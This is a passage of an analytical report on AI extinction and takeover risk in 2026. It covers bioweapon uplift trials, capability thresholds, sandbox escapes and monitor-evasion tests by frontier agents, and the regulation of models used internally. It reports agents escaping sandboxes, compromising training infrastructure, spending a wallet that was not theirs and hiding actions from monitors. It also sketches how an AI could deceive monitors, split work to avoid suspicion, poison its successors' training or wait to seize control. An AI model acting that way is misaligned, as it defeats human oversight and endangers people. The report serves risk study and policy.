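The known incidents don't show agents forming such an aim themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer. But a highly capable AI might cause extinction without intending to. It could alter the environment for some other purpose and be indifferent to whether people survived, a possibility that ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes. RAND's team thought that its own scenarios could not happen by accident, partly because somebody would have to hide the work from other people, but an AI that had already taken control would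 not have to hide anything.

Agents have shown some of the abilities needed to control physical systems. They have taken over servers, and GPT-6 Astra can break into well-defended software. But no agent is known to have run a chemical plant or a laboratory against its owners' wishes. An agent that broke into a plant's computers would still need someone to deliver raw materials and refit the equipment before the plant could produce something it was not built for.

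Anthropic (2026) tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without being caught by an automated monitor. The monitor almost always caught Claude Opus 5.5 when it could read the model's reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test. At that rate, if attempts were independent, it would complete ten such tasks in a row about once in 1,250 tries. A secret project lasting years would require many more than ten. However, monitoring only helps if someone acts on the alarms, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach.

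Of the things extinction would require, agents are furthest from being able to survive without people. People provide the electricity, cooling and spare parts that a data centre needs. The replication tests measure whether an agent can rent a computer and install itself there, but somebody else keeps that computer running. RAND's researchers expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An automated supply chain from mines to chip factories would be hard to hide, so the lack of evidence for one is quite informative.

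Robots could eventually change this. In a separate paper, RAND raises the possibility that a single software update might make millions of robots already in use serve a hostile AI. But somebody would first have to build millions of robots good enough to repair a power station.

### Help with biological weapons

Biology is the most direct way for a present-day model to add to the danger. A person can supply the objective and do the physical work, so the model only has to supply knowledge. A contagious disease also spreads by itself, so no large factory is needed to produce it.

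The best public experiment on this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

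Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced the participants' chances or more than doubled them. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

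The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a moderate effect. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone planning an attack would have to find or build.

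The result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The trial tested novices working with models, and the models have since changed. Novices will still be clumsy, so part of the finding may last, but developers can train models to make fewer mistakes. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025. When the results came out six months later, the best models could complete software tasks more than three times as long, by METR's measure. This doesn't show that they had improved as much in biology, but we can't assume that they hadn't improved at all. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

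Developers need an answer before they release a model, so they mostly rely on faster tests. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and even the small Haiku 5.5 as meeting CB-1, partly as a precaution, because it found it hard to be fully confident whether any model did. Its products therefore included filters to block requests for help with known weapons. With these safeguards, Anthropic considered the risk of a catastrophe from such weapons "low but not negligible".

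Anthropic found that none of the four models met CB-2. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 reported that it struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that non-expert users did not notice. Even so, the models may have fallen short only narrowly. *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June, describes Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

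A model can do that and still fall short of CB-2, because the threshold is very demanding. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, but now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Read strictly, the new wording could miss a model that makes experts much faster without replacing them. METR found the same gap in Anthropic's February report on automated research. But MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, reports that Anthropic also considers whether a model meaningfully speeds up experts.

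MCNAIR also points out that the decision depends heavily on tests that need human experts. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May. Tests with experts are probably more realistic, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

CB-2 matters more for extinction. Help with a known disease might contribute to millions of deaths, but no known disease has come close to killing everyone. Researchers disagree widely about the danger from new ones. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one paper that describes extinction from an engineered pathogen as extremely unlikely, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance in the coming century. Both assessments rest largely on judgement because such an extinction has never happened.

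### Hiring people and taking over machines

Software skill might be enough if an AI could get people to do everything else. The Existential Risk Observatory made this argument in its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). An AI could steal money from banks, hire people for the physical work, and use the media to manipulate people into not resisting.

On this view, RAND set the wrong threshold, because an AI does not have to kill everyone to take control, and once in control it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population of 9 million.

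Parts of this are easy to believe. One of OpenAI's agents has already spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that wasn't its own, and contractors often do small jobs without knowing what they are for. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI that controlled only computers would need people or machines to enforce its orders, and its victims could disconnect the computers, though doing so would be very disruptive. The example better explains why a loss of control might last. Allied armies eventually freed the Netherlands, but if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside force to free it.

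Every person an AI hires might report it. If it hired 200 people and each had a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and telling the authorities, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. If it divided the work so well that each person's chance fell to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 18%. The plan's success therefore depends on how innocent each job looks. Work with dangerous materials rarely looks innocent, and suppliers may ask who the customer is.

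Hiring workers would not solve the problem of scale either. Making 300 million tonnes of gas over 20 years would mean producing 15 million tonnes a year while hiding the purpose from inspectors and from scientists who measure the atmosphere.

Confusion might give an attacker more time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. While officials are unsure, they may hesitate to shut anything down, or may wrongly blame another country. That mistake could kill far more people than the cyberattack if both countries had nuclear weapons.

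### How a more capable successor changes the assessment

A successor far more capable than its makers would find some of these steps much easier. It might lack the weaknesses that keep Claude below CB-2 and be able to design a pathogen that today's specialists could not. It might also deceive people over long periods, plan around monitors, and split a project into jobs that made nobody suspicious.

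A successor would gain less on the physical steps, because factories take time to build and experiments take time to run, however intelligent the planner is. But it could look for a plan that needed fewer of these steps. It could also do much of the work openly. People want useful robots, so an AI that designed good ones could get companies to build them by the million and customers to pay for them. Ordinary business might then give it the ability to survive without human upkeep, which is the ability today's agents most clearly lack.

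This also means that a long list of obstacles, such as RAND's four requirements, is better protection against a coding agent than against a superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI had a 10% chance of meeting each requirement by some date. If the chances were independent, it would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting all four. But greater intelligence would help with most of them at once, and if they tended to be met together, the chance of meeting all four could be close to 10%.

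The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that RAND's researchers tried to predict what something much smarter than themselves would do, and then considered only three of its options. A commenter on the reply asked for a concrete example of another method. The request is fair, because nobody can estimate the probability of a plan that nobody has described. But the lack of an example doesn't rule out other methods, since a successor might think of some that people haven't.

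It could also wait. RAND's scenarios involve an AI that must act while people can still stop it. But if people trusted an AI and it earned them money, they might see no reason to switch it off, and it could let them build the power stations, robots and chip factories it would later need.

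## When an early product is dangerous

Mowshowitz's verdict on Devin made a joking exception for companies that dislike shipping early products. Behind the joke is a serious assumption that a company's first product is weak only if the company releases it early. A company that spends long enough improving a system in private may have a first release far more capable than anything else on the market.

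Anthropic estimates that the length of task agents can complete doubles every four months. If a team kept up this pace in secret for a year, the agent it released could complete tasks eight times as long as the agent it started with could. After two years, the tasks could be 64 times as long.

Cognition could hardly have done this in 2024. Devin ran on models from other companies, which sold them to everyone else too, so holding Devin back would mostly have hidden a scaffold. Only a company that trains its own frontier models can get far ahead of the public, so the exception matters much more for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Cognition.

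### Models the public has not used

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed Model 2, which the company intends to use only for its own work. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) on his blog thezvi, quotes the company calling it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Its lead was therefore much clearer on the work that produces the next model. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 many general skills.

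The risk report describes the situation on 15 July. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, so it had two newer models within about three months. Even a model sold to the public can do more inside the company, which can run it for longer and in more copies. In an offhand estimate quoted by Mowshowitz, Peter Wildeford puts the difference in computing power at something like 10,000 times.

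Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. In *Claude Mythos*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. He thinks a public release would have let anyone with a credit card find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. He is taking Anthropic's word for much of this, but notes that the largest technology and security companies joined the programme, which they would probably not have done if Anthropic were bluffing.

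OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

These cases show that the exception already occurs, although the known gaps have lasted months rather than years. Competition and the need for revenue give companies a strong reason to release their models. That reason would weaken if a model became more valuable to its developer as a researcher than as a product.

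### A stronger model in the same product

Customers decide how far to trust an agent by watching it work. They might let it edit their code after a good week and give it the password to a live database after a good month. If the supplier then replaces the model, the new one keeps these permissions even though nobody has seen how it uses them.

People who had worked with Devin's old model would have had no warning of Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of cutting work short. That habit was harmless, but a new tendency to work around security blocks would be harmful.

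A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous if people trust it more. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview takes fewer mistaken or overeager actions than earlier models, but expects people to give it more important work with less supervision. If a new model makes serious mistakes half as often per task, but its users give it six times as many tasks, the number of serious mistakes triples.

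An agent can also change while its model stays the same. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) points out that safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so a company that rewrites the scaffold between assessments may not have to test the agent again. Its example is an agent that writes a script for testing its changes in isolation and keeps using it, which lets the agent make repairs it previously couldn't check. The paper proposes, but does not run, an experiment to measure how much this adds. The large gains of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also kept its model fixed, suggest that this concern is justified.

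### Permissions and intentions

If an agent has its owner's password, the system it logs into usually can't distinguish the agent's commands from the owner's. In 2024, Mowshowitz suggested running Devin on a separate computer that held no passwords he cared about. He expected many people not to bother unless this was the default. The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database shows what can happen when such separation isn't the default.

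AI companies make similar mistakes. According to Mowshowitz's list, one of the incidents in Anthropic's August report involved unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

A user who wants to cause harm will grant the agent whatever permissions it needs. The model's good behaviour helps only if the model detects what the user is doing, and the operators of the espionage campaign that used Claude disguised their purpose.

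Restricting access to an early agent reduces the chance that a malicious user gets it. If one person in a million would use the agent for a terrible purpose, a group of 1,000 randomly chosen users has a 0.1% chance of including at least one such person. Careful selection should lower that chance further, but an attacker can also steal an approved user's account.

### Many copies at once

Running more copies of an agent makes rare successes likely. If a single agent had a 0.1% chance of finding a way into a network, and 1,200 agents tried independently, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. The successful agent could then tell the others, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

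But copies of a model are not independent. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents on 55 software issues, using two Claude models and three ways of giving feedback. Every round included at least one issue that none of the 30 agents solved, and overall, most of the agents failed on 23 of the issues. If half of all networks could be entered only with an idea that the model never produces, the chance of success in the example above would fall from 70% to 35%, and adding copies could never raise it above 50%.

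Running many copies of an agent also leaves less time to respond. According to California, OpenAI took two hours to stop the September escape after detecting it. In that time, 700 agents each taking one action a minute would take 84,000 actions.

### Weights that anyone can download

A provider cannot shut off an open-weight model (one whose weights people can download). Users can also train such a model further, as Cognition did with Kimi K3, and an attacker could do this to weaken its refusals.

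OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety checks because OpenAI could not take it back after release, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The lag may have changed since then, and it may differ between hacking and general ability. It is longer when measured from the date a developer starts using a closed model internally. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after release, the developer's lead is seven months.

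Three months is not long for defenders. While testing its own security in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security problem. But they did not release a new version then, so users kept running the faulty one for more than half a year. An attacker with a downloaded model as good as OpenAI's agents could have found the same flaw.

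A criminal with one private server still cannot imitate the July breach at full scale because chips cost too much, but he may not need to if his targets have poor security.

### Agents that help to train their successors

An agent inside an AI company may meet several of these conditions at once. It can run on the newest model, in thousands of copies, with broad access to the company's code and sometimes with weaker safeguards than a customer's agent. It may also be able to reach the systems that train its successor.

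In its risk report, Anthropic considers dangers such as an agent that poisons the training data of future models or hides a back door in code for a later model to use. The analysis covers deliberate acts like these and leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. Mowshowitz thinks this is too narrow. An agent that accidentally breaks a grading program might cause the next model to be rewarded for cheating, and the result could be as bad as sabotage.

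Help Net Security reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service that ran programs in isolated environments during training, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents had got close to the systems used to train their successors, but there is no public evidence that they tried to change a successor's goals.

In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR expected such operations to become considerably harder to stop in the following months.

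### Three agents compared

| | Devin, March 2024 | Open-weight agent on a private server, late 2026 | Frontier agent inside its developer, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Resolved 13.86% of SWE-bench issues | Probably some months behind the best public models | May exceed any public model |
| Permissions | A sandbox, plus whatever the user connected | Whatever the owner grants | May include company code and training systems |
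| Who gives the orders | Early customers | The owner, with no provider watching | Staff, and sometimes other agents |
| Copies | Few | As many as the owner's chips can run | Thousands |
| Who can stop it | Cognition or its model supplier | The owner, or a company renting out the server | The developer, once it notices |
| Access to its successor's training | None | None, unless the owner trains models | Possibly direct |

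Devin in 2024 could have ruined a customer's files, but nearly everything else in its column would have kept the damage small. Giving it more passwords would have made a serious accident more likely but would not have enabled it to plan a long attack.

The open-weight agent is the most worrying of the three for ordinary crime, because its owner may be a criminal and no provider can see what it is doing. The model's ability and the number of chips available limit what it can do. For harm that spreads through later models, the agent inside the developer is much more dangerous. The people around it can switch it off and have good reasons to do so, but their main difficulty is finding out in time that they need to.

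These differences depend little on how long the product has been on sale. The name "Devin" covers both the agent that failed at six out of seven issues and the one that worked for eight hours overnight while running on Claude Fable 5. A company could launch a new agent tomorrow that uses a small, old model. An open-weight agent can become more dangerous long after its release if its owner improves the scaffold or gives it more access. To judge an agent, a customer or regulator would need to know its current model, its permissions, the number of copies, and who would notice if it went wrong.

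### Testing and limits inside the company

Companies have traditionally done most of their safety testing before a public release, which is too late if they are already using the agents themselves. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* describes a shift after the July incident to safeguards earlier in training and in more of the company's internal testing.

Even a test before internal use may come too late, because a model often uses real tools during reinforcement learning and can cause damage before its training ends. The agent that escaped on 20 September was in a training run. A developer therefore has to test partly trained versions and secure the training environment as if the model could already attack it.

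Someone also has to look at the results. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation before the company checked its records and found the problem. This makes him doubt Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal a model with seriously bad aims.

Limiting an agent's permissions is more dependable than telling it to behave, but sandboxes, like other software, have flaws. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that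 agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

But monitors can have flaws too. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A password is safest when it isn't stored on the agent's machine, because a flaw in the sandbox then can't expose it.

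### Staged access and pauses

Project Glasswing is a form of staged access, in which a developer gives a model to a few trusted users before everyone else. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, then extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

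Staged access gives defenders a head start and keeps the model away from most people who would misuse it. The head start ends when a competitor releases a similar model or an open-weight model catches up. It also does nothing to reduce the risk from the developer's own agents, which run on the model from the beginning.

Training pauses do address that risk. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August and some smaller experimental runs for longer. After the September escape, it again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days. Anthropic also halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

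OpenAI's two main pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, and smaller-scale training and testing continued during the August pause. The pauses probably did little to slow AI progress. They were more useful as time for repairs, and the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in September show that the repairs were necessary. But the September escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under new security requirements, so the first round of repairs was not enough.

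OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The pauses are evidence that it takes the promise seriously, since it lost time to its competitors by pausing. But both pauses came after an agent had escaped, and OpenAI decided for itself when the danger had passed. Pausing would be a stronger safeguard if an outside evaluator had the power to delay a restart.

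### Which rules cover internal use

The companies' own rules only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for regular risk reports and gives senior leaders and the board a chance to veto large advances. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

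Outside review has also been voluntary. METR let any company silently withdraw from its review of internal agents before the company approved the use of its private information. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders struggle to judge how fast progress is because most of the research happens inside the companies. He argues for placing independent evaluators there for this reason.

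California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But the law does not require developers to get the state's permission before they start using a model internally, and they have to publish a report on a new model only when they release it.

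New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act depends much more on release, because its duties for general-purpose models apply mainly once a provider puts a model on the market. The Act's preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model like Anthropic's Model 2, while a regulator might reply that a model which writes and trains the company's products is essential to them. If the developer is right, the Act imposes more duties on a company for selling a weak model in Europe than for using a much stronger one internally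 to help build its successor.
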